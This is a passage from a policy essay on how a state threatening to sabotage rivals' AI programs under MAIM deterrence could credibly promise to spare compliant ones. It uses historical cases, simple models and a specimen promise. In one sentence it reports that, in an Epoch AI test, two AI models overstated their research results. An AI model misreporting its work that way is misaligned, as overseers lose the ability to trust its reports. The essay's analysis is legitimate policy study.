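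Abecassis also argues that the proposal is circular. Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage is supposed to give states the leverage to demand inspections, but without inspections a state can't see whether a rival has crossed the line. He thinks the way out would be to threaten other things, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, until the rival allows inspections. That would change the demand, because staying below the line would no longer keep a state safe unless it also allowed inspections. The coercer would have to say so plainly, or an attack on a harmless project would look like proof that its promise to spare states that comply was empty.

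### What ambiguity costs a program below the line

Hendrycks and Khoja don't think a deterrer needs to draw an exact line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never specified how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. Laws also constrain people with vague words like "reasonable." But Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not shape anyone's expectations, and they want continuing talks to clarify what remains unclear.

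These comparisons support the threat better than they support the promise. A government that is unsure how much damage to the American grid would be too much can leave the grid alone and lose little. An AI developer approaches its line by doing its ordinary work, and can keep a safe distance only by giving up research that might be allowed. "Reasonable" works in law partly because a judge with no stake in the case decides what it means, whereas under MAIM the state that feels threatened would decide.

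Abecassis mentions another case, the American policy of "strategic ambiguity" about defending Taiwan. Washington does not say how it would respond to an invasion, but Beijing would know whether it had launched one. A state that wants to comply loses nothing if it doesn't know how its rival would respond to a violation, but it loses a good deal if it doesn't know what counts as a violation.

In the earlier model, a blurred line can help the coercer if the target can lower q by shrinking its program. With L still at 100, V at 200 and p at 0.7, the right side of the inequality is 60. Suppose that with a clear line the target could run a program worth 40 and put q at 0.1. The left side is 96, so the target complies. If the coercer blurs the line, the target may fear that its program already counts as over the line, and raise q to 0.4. The left side falls to 54, so keeping the program at 40 is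 now worse than defying. But if the target can shrink its program to one worth 10, and q then drops back to 0.1, the left side is 69. The target complies, and the coercer has gained more restraint than it would have with a clear line.

Vagueness can therefore make the target more cautious, as Hendrycks and Khoja hope, but only if the target believes some smaller program is safe. With a program worth 10, it will tolerate a q of only about 0.18. If it suspects that the coercer might strike a program of any size, it does better to race. A coercer that prefers ambiguity could leave the upper boundary vague, but it would need to define a lower zone and guarantee that it won't strike anything inside.

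Hendrycks and Khoja add that if talks fail, a rival can learn from early acts of sabotage that it has crossed a line. A state that believed it was complying would see such an act as a broken promise.

### How much AI research AI already does

"Fully autonomous" is hard to recognize because AI systems are taking over the research gradually. In late 2026 they do part of it, and companies measure their progress in percentages.

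OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company now has an automated "research intern," which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. OpenAI divides AI research into six phases: deciding, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. Agents do more in every phase than they did in January, but high-level planning is still a tiny part of their output, and people still set the priorities. When agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they needed at least one human intervention more than half the time.

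*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, TechRadar, November 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents now finish 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but still fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks that involve inference (running finished models).

As of May 2026, Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, with engineers directing and reviewing, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. Anthropic warns that such counts overstate the gain in productivity. Employees it surveyed in March estimated that AI had quadrupled their output, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks the true figure is a bit lower. In April, Anthropic described an experiment in which nine Claude agents worked on an AI safety problem by proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings with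 each other (The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*).

AI models are still weak at invention. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two leading models 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The better attempt achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gains, and both models overstated their results. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but that progress has been exceptionally fast.

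The words "fully autonomous" are hard to apply to laboratories like these. On a literal reading, Anthropic's nine agents were already doing autonomous AI research, and no government would attack a data center over that. On a narrower reading, a company could hand all its research to agents, have one person approve a list of experiments each week, and maintain that the research was not fully autonomous. Neither reading matches what the coercer fears, so it would probably rely on its own sense of danger, which the target cannot see.

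A more precise line has drawbacks too. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found researchers divided on red lines for autonomous research. One said that the more concrete a line is, the "more decoupled" it becomes from the intelligence explosion that worries people, and another feared that a line drawn too early would handicap useful work. A former researcher at a leading lab called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy." A crude rule will miss some dangerous projects, which hurts the coercer, but the target would gladly accept one that lets it tell quickly whether its data centers are safe.

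OpenAI's experience suggests how much a target could keep under a narrow red line. In August, the company put security restrictions on work with its Astra models. Over the next week, computing power for certain experiments on those models fell by 59 percent, but work on other models offset about 85 percent of the drop. A state that gave up recursion could probably redeploy its chips similarly, but a rival monitoring its electricity use would see almost no change.

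An outside body might be able to judge which side of the line a program is on. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in one of Anthropic's risk reports, then updated its review to cover changes to the report. METR reached its judgment by assessing an argument, so a government that relied on such a verdict would want to know in advance who would make it.

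### Two demands tied to one punishment

Even a perfectly worded line does not protect a target that the coercer would punish for something else. Pauly calls demands "entangled" when a coercer ties several of them to the same punishment, so that a target that gives in on one can still be punished for the others. His main example is South Africa.

From the mid-1970s, other governments wanted South Africa to join the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and to end apartheid, the system under which a white minority ruled and segregated everyone else. The penalties for each soon became hard to separate. In June 1977 the IAEA's board voted South Africa out of its seat in a resolution that cited apartheid. That August, after Soviet satellites had spotted the Kalahari test site, American officials showed the South Africans photographs of it and threatened serious consequences. South Africa promised not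 to test, but its embassy in Washington advised that American pressure on white-ruled southern Africa now had a momentum of its own. Andre Buys, who later led the state arms company's working group on nuclear strategy, recalled the conclusion: "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty." South Africa finished its first nuclear device by the end of 1979.

In 1981 President Ronald Reagan told the South African foreign minister that he was not pressing for majority rule. He also eased off on the nuclear demand, so it is unknown what separating the two demands would have achieved. In September 1985, with creditors calling in loans, a South African cabinet committee reviewed the weapons program and kept its target of seven bombs. The next year the US Congress overrode Reagan's veto to pass the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act, which put both demands into one law. An American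 envoy told the foreign minister that relief from the broader sanctions would depend on political reform.

South Africa had other reasons to want a bomb. Cuban troops were in Angola, and it had no ally it could count on. It eventually disarmed mainly because apartheid was ending and its white leaders did not want a Black government to inherit the weapons, as Pauly accepts. Separating the demands might therefore not have stopped the program, though it would have removed one of its supporters' arguments. It would also have had a moral drawback if South Africa had signed the treaty in exchange for less pressure on apartheid.

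Pauly's remedy is to give each demand its own punishment, so that a state that meets one demand gets some relief. For South Africa, that might have meant offering reactor fuel in return for joining the treaty and keeping the trade sanctions until apartheid ended.

### What the United States and China would have to separate

The United States and China are in disputes over advanced chips, Taiwan and cyber operations. If American officials considered sabotage an appropriate response to any of these disputes, China's data centers would be at risk even if China held back from recursion.

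A new dispute can also undo a bargain that both sides have kept. In September 2023 Iran released five detained Americans, and the United States let $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue move to Qatar for Iran's use. Before Iran had used any of the money, Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel. The United States then pressed Qatar to freeze the funds again.

To avoid this, a coercer could sabotage AI programs only when a target crosses the AI line, and use other penalties in other disputes. It would need to make the broader kind of promise, one that holds in any dispute, because a target can't check its motives. Otherwise, a coercer that disabled a compliant data center could always say it was responding to something else. Separating AI sabotage from other disputes is politically difficult, since people who care most about Taiwan or chips will not want to lose a means of pressure. Pauly sees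 that difficulty as an advantage, because a coercer that meant to cheat would be less willing to accept it.

Some hostile acts should stay outside the promise. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that spying on rival AI development and preparing attacks on data centers are routine work for intelligence agencies and cyber commands, even when little is at stake. If a coercer promised to stop these activities, the target would probably soon catch it breaking its word, and then doubt the rest of the promise. The coercer also needs intelligence to know who is below the line.

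If the promise leaves out espionage, a target that finds an intruder in its network can't easily tell whether he came to read files or to wreck them. The promise would have to let the coercer look but forbid it to alter, delete or interrupt anything. Even so, each intrusion the target discovers will raise q a little, which gives the coercer a reason to spy less than it could.

The promise could also leave out export controls on chips, but these controls can become a substitute for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years, which would slowly do a compliant program much of the damage an attack would. A coercer that won't give up its controls could at least promise not to tighten them in response to anything the target reveals while complying, since inspections would otherwise help it choose what to cut off next.

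### Moving the line, private companies and second chances

Hendrycks and Khoja want states to keep clarifying and updating their lines, and a coercer may have an honest reason to ask for a stricter one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better hardware and algorithms will probably make any deterrence regime temporary. A cap on computing power that prevents dangerous models today would allow them a few years later. But if the coercer can lower the line at will, the target will see it as the first in a series of demands, a form of salami slicing by the coercer.

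Few governments would believe a promise never to lower the line. A promise to hold it for a fixed term is easier to believe, especially with a long notice period in which programs that met the old line stay protected. The promise would also be more believable if the coercer accepted the same line at home, since lowering it would then also restrict its own programs. MAIM, as Abecassis describes it, already expects states to limit their own AI development.

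Private companies complicate the promise because they run many of the most advanced projects. *Against racing to AGI* warns that in a deterrence regime there is always someone who "doesn't get the word." A company might start a recursion without its government's knowledge, and if the promise covered the whole country, every other laboratory there could lose its protection. Applying the promise to each project separately avoids this.

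Data centers are harder to divide up. One building may hold a forbidden project alongside a bank's records and a hospital's software, as the Gulf data centers that Iran struck served both civilians and the American military. A promise to spare the whole building would let developers protect a forbidden project by housing it with the bank's records. If the promise covers only the compliant customers, they may still lose everything in an attack on the project. One compromise is to spare the building but allow action confined to the forbidden project, which also gives the building's owner a reason to remove it.

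The last of these clauses concerns a state that has crossed the line and wants to return. If nothing it does can restore its protection, it has no reason to stop. The 1986 US sanctions law against South Africa is a useful model. It listed five conditions for lifting the sanctions, including the release of political prisoners, the legalization of banned parties and the start of talks on democracy. When President F. W. de Klerk visited the White House in September 1990 and complained that the sanctions were still in place, George H. W. Bush told him he had to meet all five conditions. De Klerk had done so by June 1991, and Bush lifted the sanctions on July 10.

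None of the five required a confession. South Africa secretly took its bombs apart, joined the treaty in July 1991 and declared its highly enriched uranium without mentioning weapons. The inspectors concentrated on accounting for the uranium and did not press South Africa about weapons. "They never asked us, so we never had to lie," recalled Waldo Stumpf, the former head of the country's Atomic Energy Corporation. De Klerk revealed the arsenal in March 1993. His officials had feared that if they admitted it early they would be treated like Iraq, so the inspectors' restraint probably made it easier for them to comply.

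Models are so easy to copy that AI has no close equivalent of uranium accounting, though chips are easier to count. A clause on second chances could require the target to stop the project, delete the resulting models in front of observers, and show what its chips are now doing. Deletion also matters to the coercer, because a state that could cross the line, keep its gains and return to safety would have a strong reason to try.

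### A specimen promise

Here is a weak version, of the kind a head of government might put in a speech.

> We will not allow any country to seize control of the world through AI. Countries that develop AI responsibly have nothing to fear from us.

A stronger version might read as follows. The numbers are placeholders.

> For the next two years, we will treat a project as crossing the line if more than 1,000 AI agents choose and run AI experiments in it for over two weeks, and people review fewer than one in ten of those experiments before the results go into a new model. We will not damage, disable, alter or interrupt any other AI project of your government or companies, or any data center they use, whatever our other disputes, unless our armed forces are fighting each other. We will go on gathering intelligence and controlling chip exports, but we will not tighten those controls because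 of anything you show us in order to comply. We accept the same line for our own projects. We will not lower it during the two years, and we will give a year's notice before lowering it after that. If a project crosses the line, we will tell you and give you ten days to stop it. If we then act, we will act against that project alone. Our promise will cover the developer again once it has stopped the project, deleted the resulting models in front of observers and shown what its chips are doing. We will not ask about earlier work.

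The stronger version replaces "seize control" and "responsibly," which describe intentions, with an activity that people can count. It would not cover a developer with 900 agents, and it might not cover one whose reviewers barely read what they approve. A coercer that can't accept those gaps should change the numbers before making the promise, because reinterpreting them later would amount to breaking it. OpenAI would probably have been below this line in September 2026, when its researchers still set the priorities.

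A promise that a complying state has "nothing to fear" is false when a leader makes it, since the spying and the chip controls will continue. The stronger version admits this and lists the acts that the coercer gives up. The exception for fighting is a large loophole, but few targets would believe a promise without it. The exception refers to armed forces fighting because "war" or "crisis" could be stretched to cover a blockade or a week of heavy cyberattacks.

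A term, a notice period and a line that binds both sides let the target plan at least two years of research. How much warning a coercer can offer after a breach depends on how fast it expects a recursion to go. A coercer that accepted Hendrycks and Khoja's estimate of months could give ten days' warning, and perhaps more. One that shared Abecassis's fear of a recursion lasting days could not wait, and would have to draw the line earlier and ask the target to give up more.

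The sixth clause lets a government shut down a project it is ashamed of without first giving its rival grounds for attack. The coercer must then rely on its own intelligence services to learn how far the project had gone.

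## Controlling everyone who could carry out the threat

The sample promise uses "we" throughout, and a rival would want to know who that includes. Even if a government sincerely promises to spare a program, an ally, one of its own agencies or its successor could still strike that program.

Pauly illustrates this with an example from the Seven Years' War. In August 1757 the French general Louis-Joseph de Montcalm accepted the surrender of Fort William Henry, a British post, and agreed to let its garrison of 2,300 withdraw to nearby Fort Edward. His Native allies had paddled hundreds of miles to fight with plunder as their only pay, and the terms denied it to them. As the British marched out, warriors attacked the columns and caused dozens of casualties. Montcalm had not planned the attack, but he had lost control of allies who never accepted his bargain. The British later used the "massacre"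 to justify vicious reprisals against First Nations.

Pauly sorts coalition members by how much they want from the target. Those who would settle for less than the coercer would are partners and will go along with the deal. Those who want more are potential spoilers if they can punish the target on their own. The coercer often recruits spoilers itself, because a threat looks more serious with more people behind it.

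Control can also fail because an order arrives minutes late. In 1940 a German commander outside Rotterdam threatened to bomb the city and had a raid prepared to make the threat more believable. While exchanging messages with the Dutch, he ordered the raid held, but the order reached the air base late. The bombers dropped sixty tons of bombs on the city even though it had surrendered.

### Several states with the same target

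If the United States promises to spare a Chinese program that stays below the line, other governments could still sabotage it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a world of sabotage threats can be stable only if each side can see and disable the other's projects. But each additional government with those abilities could also undermine a promise by sabotaging a program that another government has promised to spare.

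A state's allies could undermine its promise. Hendrycks and Khoja argue in AI Frontiers that a recursion would gravely concern even the friends of the state attempting it, because they too would suffer if that state lost control of the result. An American ally with that fear might set a stricter limit than Washington and sabotage a Chinese program that Washington considered compliant. China would probably assume that the Americans had helped.

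In the earlier model, though, a spoiler matters less than one might expect if it would strike whether or not the target complied. Suppose L is still 100, V is 200 and K is 40, and the coercer has a 0.6 chance of striking a defiant program and a 0.05 chance of striking a compliant one. The left side of the inequality is 93 and the right side is 80, so the target complies. If a third state has a 0.3 chance of striking either way, both sides shrink by 30 percent, to about 65 and 56. The target still complies, though it gains less by doing so.

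The result changes if complying makes a program easier to hit. A compliant program stays open to view for years, while a defiant one hides and tries to finish quickly. If the third state has a 0.3 chance of striking the compliant program but only a 0.1 chance of striking the defiant one, the right side rises from 56 to 72. The left side falls from 65 to 57, because it includes the safety gained by complying, and that gain shrinks when defiance becomes less dangerous. The target then defies the coercer even though the coercer has not changed its conduct. A coercer should therefore worry most about spoilers who could exploit the openness its bargain requires.

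Russia might be one such state. Oscar Delaney, the IAPS analyst, thinks it may have more reason than China to attack American AI projects, since it has no other way to compete. Hendrycks and Khoja also had Russia in mind when they warned that a desperate state might choose preventive war. A bargain between Washington and Beijing could make a Russian attack more or less likely. Russia would be safer if neither power were racing for dominance. But both would keep improving their AI below the line, and if they also tightened security against theft, Russia would fall further behind with no means of catching up.

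Washington restrained Israel during the Iran talks by withholding aircraft and bombs, but it could not restrain Russia that way. It could try to keep Russia from despairing, perhaps by sharing inspection results, and it should say plainly that its promise does not cover what Russia does. Russia seems unlikely to wage open war against two nuclear powers. Quietly damaging a Chinese data center and letting Beijing blame Washington would be much less risky.

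### Agencies, lawmakers and successors

When a leader promises to spare a rival, more than one agency may already have an attack on the rival's data centers prepared. The warning in *Against racing to AGI* about someone who "doesn't get the word" applies to these agencies as well as to private companies. A unit that hears of the promise too late, or never hears of it, can carry out its attack and break the promise without disobeying anyone.

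Targets also notice when officials contradict each other, and promises from some officials do little to reassure a target if the others might prevail. In 2017 President Trump described the United States as "locked and loaded" against North Korea, while two of his cabinet members wrote in a newspaper that they had no interest in regime change. A North Korean official called the United States "a divided country" and said he could not understand how the cabinet members could contradict the president so clearly.

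A legislature can stop a leader from ending a punishment. In 2017 Congress imposed sanctions on Russia for interfering in the 2016 election and limited the president's power to lift them. To ease the sanctions over cyberattacks, he had to provide evidence that Russia had tried to reduce its intrusions, and Congress then had at least 30 days to vote on the change. Congress does not run covert operations, so it could not sabotage a Chinese program itself. But it could require the president to certify every year that the program was harmless, or add conditions about Taiwan. China would then have to satisfy people who had never agreed to the bargain.

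A successor is harder to guard against because he can disown the promise openly and legally, as Trump did with the Iran deal. Pauly suspects that large swings between parties make democracies especially prone to this. A two-year promise made by an American president in January 2027 would run out as the next president took office, and a longer one would have to be kept by somebody who had not made it. A Chinese promise would depend heavily on Xi Jinping, and outsiders can only guess whether his successor would keep it.

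Secret operations may survive a change of government better than promises do. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) draws on press reports that a cyber campaign against Iran's uranium enrichment began under George W. Bush and that Barack Obama chose to speed it up.

### Damage that nobody claims

That campaign included Stuxnet, a computer worm that most accounts attribute to the United States and Israel. American officials distinguish covert action, which hides who was responsible, from clandestine action, which also hides the act itself. The victim of a clandestine attack may not realize it was attacked and may blame bad luck or bad engineers instead.

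Around 2008, engineers at Iran's Natanz plant noticed that perhaps more than 20 percent of their centrifuges were failing, when they might have expected up to 10 percent. They could not tell whether the cause was poor parts, incompetence or sabotage. Managers shut down large blocks of machines, and some scientists lost their jobs. The sabotage, carried out with a computer worm, destroyed as many as a thousand centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, according to a chapter published by the Carnegie Endowment. Computer security experts in Belarus discovered the worm in 2010, and the full story took another year or two to come out. The Obama administration had reportedly been exploring a nuclear deal with Iran since 2009.

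Stuxnet broke no promise, because Iran had not yet agreed to the limits under discussion. If Iran had been complying with a bargain, it would have spent about two years blaming its own staff for the damage while the other side broke its word. During that time, Iran could not have told from events inside the plant whether the other side was keeping its promise.

Vićić and colleagues think the sabotage helped diplomacy because it made Iran's leaders doubt that their scientists could succeed. They admit that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise, and the oil sanctions of 2012 are at least as good an explanation for the deal. They also give a reason why this effect would not last. In their model, a government sees only a signal of how well its project is going, and a hidden attack weakens that signal. Suppose an attack halves the project's apparent chance of success. If the project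 looks 20 percent likely to succeed, and the government sees an even chance of sabotage, it will estimate the true chance at 30 percent.

The more the government expects sabotage, the closer its estimate moves to 40 percent and the less the failures discourage it. Once it is certain of sabotage, the attacker gains nothing from further attacks but cannot easily stop, because the government would become overconfident if it kept correcting for attacks that had ended. A state that never sabotages anyone loses too, since its rival will blame real failures on sabotage. An honest coercer therefore has its own reasons to want the target to know that it is not attacking.

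After a fire at its Natanz nuclear plant in 2020, Iran immediately blamed Israel, whose defense minister, Benny Gantz, replied that not every event in Iran "is necessarily related to us." In April 2021 a blackout struck the plant while Iran was negotiating with the United States. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, blamed "the Zionists" and told lawmakers that Natanz could now be filled with more advanced centrifuges. If Israel caused the blackout, it was damaging a program that the United States, its closest ally, was trying to limit by agreement. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a website on defense and strategy, Israel's covert actions may have led Iran to speed up its nuclear program.

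A state can suspect sabotage even when none has occurred. After a run of missile failures, Kim Jong Un reportedly ordered a search for spies and an investigation into whether the United States was sabotaging North Korea's tests. Experts still disagree about whether any such operation took place.

Hendrycks and Khoja write that MAIM "doesn't depend on attribution," because the risk of sabotage can deter whether or not anyone can trace it. They are right about the threat, since a government considering a rush to build superintelligence only has to expect that somebody will stop it. But the promise to spare those that comply comes from one particular state, and the target can check it only if it can tell that state's acts apart from accidents and everyone else's acts.

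*Deterring Cyber Coercion* argues that people exaggerate the problem of attribution, because a state that attacks to get something must have an interest in the outcome, and that interest reveals who it is. This argument works fairly well when sabotage follows a clear violation, but badly when the target is a compliant program, since the coercer has no obvious motive for hitting it and several other states may have one. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender that faces several possible attackers in this way. If one of them already has a reputation for sabotage, the victim will tend to suspect it first, which gives the others some cover.

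AI could make it harder to tell who carried out an attack. Wildeford and Delaney warn that AI might imitate another country's coding style and communications, and that swarms of AI systems might carry out attacks with no clear operator.

The victim may blame the coercer without waiting for evidence. Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024) argue in *Can you have it both ways?* that the targets of unclaimed attacks tend to be angry, and that anger makes people confident about whom to blame even when they know little, while outsiders with the same information are less sure. An experiment in which about 400 people read about an imaginary terrorist attack gave this some support, though a government with forensic experts may judge more carefully than a member of the public. If the argument holds for governments, a state whose compliant program broke down might leave the bargain, certain that the coercer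 had betrayed it, but fail to persuade anyone else.

A third party could cause this on purpose. Pischedda and colleagues note that some terrorists leave attacks unclaimed because their only aim is to destroy trust in a peace process. A state that disliked a bargain over AI could carry out unclaimed sabotage for the same reason.

### What a coercer could do about it

Each available remedy weakens the threat. In the running example, if a remedy lowers p, the chance of a strike after defiance, by 5 percentage points, the left side of the inequality falls by 5 and the right side rises by 10. Each point off q, the chance of a strike after compliance, adds only 1.4 to the left side, so q has to fall by nearly 11 points to leave the target as willing to comply as before.

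A coercer could promise to admit its sabotage. Within days of sabotaging an AI project, it would tell the victim that it had done so and which part of the line the project had crossed. An analysis of cyber operations in War on the Rocks points out that an attacker can claim credit publicly or privately, and a private message would be enough here. A compliant state that suffered a failure and received no message would then have some reason to look for another culprit. That reason would be weak at first, because a coercer that was cheating would also stay silent. It would become stronger once the coercer had admitted to a few attacks on programs that really had crossed the line.

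Claiming responsibility for an attack may even make the threat work better. Pischedda and Cheon (2023), in *The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond*, report that people are less likely to favor complying with an attacker's demands when nobody has claimed the attack. But the attacker would lose deniability. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, sets separate thresholds for covert and overt sabotage, and a coercer that admitted everything would give up some covert options. It might then hesitate to act at all, which lowers p. Governments usually stay silent to give the victim room to save face instead of retaliating. *Denying the Obvious* doubts that this works when everyone can see who was responsible, and cites a survey experiment that found no significant difference in people's wish to escalate. Losing deniability may therefore matter less than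 officials fear, at least when responsibility is obvious.

The coercer could also bind its allies to the same terms. Each ally able to reach the target's data centers would endorse the same red line in writing, and the coercer would stop sharing intelligence with any ally that broke it. The allies would probably ask for a stricter line in return. The coercer would have to refuse or offer them something else, since a line that satisfied the most anxious ally might let the target keep too little to make complying worthwhile. Restraining allies would also weaken the threat, because a target has less to fear from defiance if only one state may strike. Accepting these drawbacks might itself reassure the target. Pauly argues that a coercer looking for a pretext to attack has little reason to restrain others who want the same thing.

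The two states would need a channel for asking about failures that remain unexplained. The target would report a suspicious breakdown, and the coercer would have to answer within, say, three days. Hardware faults often interrupt large training runs, and the channel would be useless if every fault led to an accusation, so the states could agree beforehand on a normal rate of failure. Reporting a breakdown would mean admitting a weakness to a rival, so the target might prefer to say nothing.

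The channel would also create problems for the coercer. If it answered only when it was innocent, rivals would take its silence as a confession. It would also have to give up the advantage that Stuxnet offered, of letting a rival blame its own engineers. A denial without evidence would prove little, and providing evidence might reveal how much access the coercer's spies have. The channel would probably be most useful when a third state was responsible and the coercer could help identify it.

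Finally, the coercer could require its head of government to approve in writing each act of sabotage against a rival's AI. The rule would also cover allies using American or Chinese tools and AI agents that could act without an operator. The government would tell the rival about the rule, and promise to disown any sabotage that broke it and repair the damage. This rule would have helped little at Rotterdam, where the person with authority gave the right order too late. The government would therefore also need to keep attacks switched off until the leader approved them, rather than set them to go ahead unless someone called them off.

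Central control makes the threat slower to carry out. The delay matters little if a recursion takes months, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, but it could make the threat ineffective if one takes days. Central control also makes defiance a little less frightening, because the target no longer has to fear that a commander will act on his own. Requiring a vote of Congress would be a firmer check, but the debate would make the plan public and warn the target.

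*Superintelligence Strategy* mentions joint off-switches as a more cooperative alternative to sabotage. If any one of several governments could use the switch, each government added would be another that could break the promise by shutting down a project that had complied. If they all had to agree, the target's own government could block the shutdown, and the threat would be gone.

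## Avoiding strikes on compliant programs by mistake

A government could intend to keep its promise, get all its agencies and allies to cooperate, and still sabotage a compliant program because its intelligence was wrong. A target's estimate of q, the chance of a strike despite compliance, therefore has to account for honest mistakes.

### How often an honest coercer would be wrong

Suppose a coercer conducts 2,000 reviews of rival AI programs over several years, and the program is in breach in 100 of them and compliant in the other 1,900. The coercer's monitoring flags 90 percent of the breaches but also 10 percent of the compliant programs, so it flags 90 programs that are in breach and 190 that are not. If the coercer struck at every flag, about two in three strikes would hit a compliant program.

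These rates are invented, but whenever breaches are rare, there are so many compliant programs that a modest error rate produces more false alarms than true ones. Successful deterrence makes this worse by making breaches rarer. If only 1 program in 100 is in breach, the same monitoring flags 18 violators and 198 compliant programs, so 8 percent of the flagged programs are in breach.

The coercer could wait for a second, independent check of the same quality. The table uses the original rate of 1 breach in 20.

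| When the coercer acts | Flagged programs that are in breach | Compliant programs flagged | Breaches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a single check flags the program | 32% | 10% | 10% |
| Only when both checks flag it | 81% | 1% | 19% |
| When either of two checks flags it | 22% | 19% | 1% |

Requiring both checks to flag a program before striking it, rather than just one, spares 171 compliant programs but misses 9 more violators. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss a breach than to strike a compliant program. Striking after one flag makes sense only if a missed breach is at least twice as bad, while striking after two makes sense even if it is only a quarter as bad. Leaders who believe that a missed breach means subjugation may think it is far worse than that. If they consider it more than 19 times as bad, they would favor attacking a program about which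 they had no evidence, because 1 program in 20 is in breach.

False flags matter to the target because it risks one every year that it complies. Suppose the coercer reviews each program once a year and acts on 70 percent of its flags, since it will sometimes be unwilling to attack a nuclear power. A state that races for superintelligence faces one review before it gets there. Let L, V and K be 100, 200 and 40, as before. With one check, the chance of a strike on a racing state (p) is 0.63 and the chance of a strike on a compliant one (q) is 0.07 a year, and the target will agree to stay below the line for three years but not for four. With two checks, p falls only to 0.57 while q falls to 0.007 a year, and the target will agree to ten years.

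A second check helps this much only if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. A large, permitted training run draws a lot of power and gives off a lot of heat, so an electricity meter and a thermal camera would probably raise the same false alarm. If the second check repeats half of the first one's false alarms, only 46 percent of the programs that both checks flag are in breach. A coercer would do better to pair evidence from outside the building with a different kind, such as records from the chips.

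### The pressure to act on weak evidence

A coercer could wait for the second check, but its leaders may be impatient. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper, builds a framework of the factors that push states toward preventive war and applies it to three AGI scenarios. Another version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, quoted in the AI research newsletter Import AI, names four of these factors: the kind of shift in power a state expects, how well different preventive strategies would work, what the state would lose by using them, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems.

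According to the study, war is unlikely in absolute terms, but an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI is relatively more likely than an attack to prevent one. This is analysts' reasoning about a situation that has never occurred, and it concerns war more than quiet sabotage, which is easier to try. But if it is right, a compliant state that has fallen behind should worry most about the promise of the leading state, which may regard any follower as a threat.

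According to the same study, an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect change to be rapid and the first mover's lead to last. Import AI argues that officials ought to know what powerful AI could do, but that persuading them may make them more willing to attack.

Karl Mueller, one of the three RAND critics of MAIM, takes a similar view in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays. He thinks leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than the rate of progress, and advises a country that is ahead not to oversell AGI's military potential. He admits that the US government has little influence over this compared with companies that want to attract investment. In another essay, the political scientist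 James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let any state disarm a well-protected nuclear arsenal, because the attack would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse together. A leader who believed Fearon would think a missed breach much less catastrophic, and could wait for better evidence before striking.

RAND has also run exercises in which participants advise the US government after a sudden development in AI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report that the advice depended on how much time participants thought was left, which in turn depended on what they took "AGI" to mean. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its usual processes. Those processes normally give officials a chance to ask whether the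 evidence is sound.

In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, participants played a committee of the National Security Council responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who was responsible emerged as a key need. A government that wrongly traced such agents to a rival's compliant laboratory might strike it, and the laboratory would not know why.

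Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr expect this pressure to be constant under MAIM. They think it would be so hard to tell when a rival's program had become dangerous that each side would be almost paranoid about the other. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats their warning of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

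Poor evidence can also make leaders cautious. Mueller thinks that they tend not to take large risks knowingly when they go to war, and that a major war between great powers is the easiest kind of attack to deter. He worries more about limited actions, which look safer, cheaper and easier to hide. A mistaken strike on a compliant program would therefore probably be covert.

A state that threatens sabotage would have less reason to strike on a single warning sign if it expected to survive a breach it had missed. The AGI Rideout strategy from RAND aims to make such surprises less dangerous by combining a more resilient AI ecosystem with ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces.

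### How opening up can make a program less safe

States usually don't let inspectors in, even though the target holds the best evidence of its own compliance and inspections might seem enough to end the false alarms. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why.

In their model, the first state could secretly arm, and the second could respond with war, an arms race or a deal. The first state chooses whether to allow monitoring, which makes cheating easier to detect but may also show the second state how to fight more effectively. A deal is therefore possible only if monitoring can reveal enough to deter the first state from cheating, because it would expect to be caught, without revealing so much that the second state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

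In the model, the states always reach a deal if monitoring reveals only whether the state that might arm is cheating, however tempting it is to cheat. Distrust of that state is therefore not enough to block an agreement. The obstacle is that the monitoring state can't commit not to exploit what it sees. The same problem makes coercive assurance hard to believe.

Coe and Vaynman's model also assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm. They note that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but that deals become harder to sustain as the rate rises, because a state might comply and still be punished.

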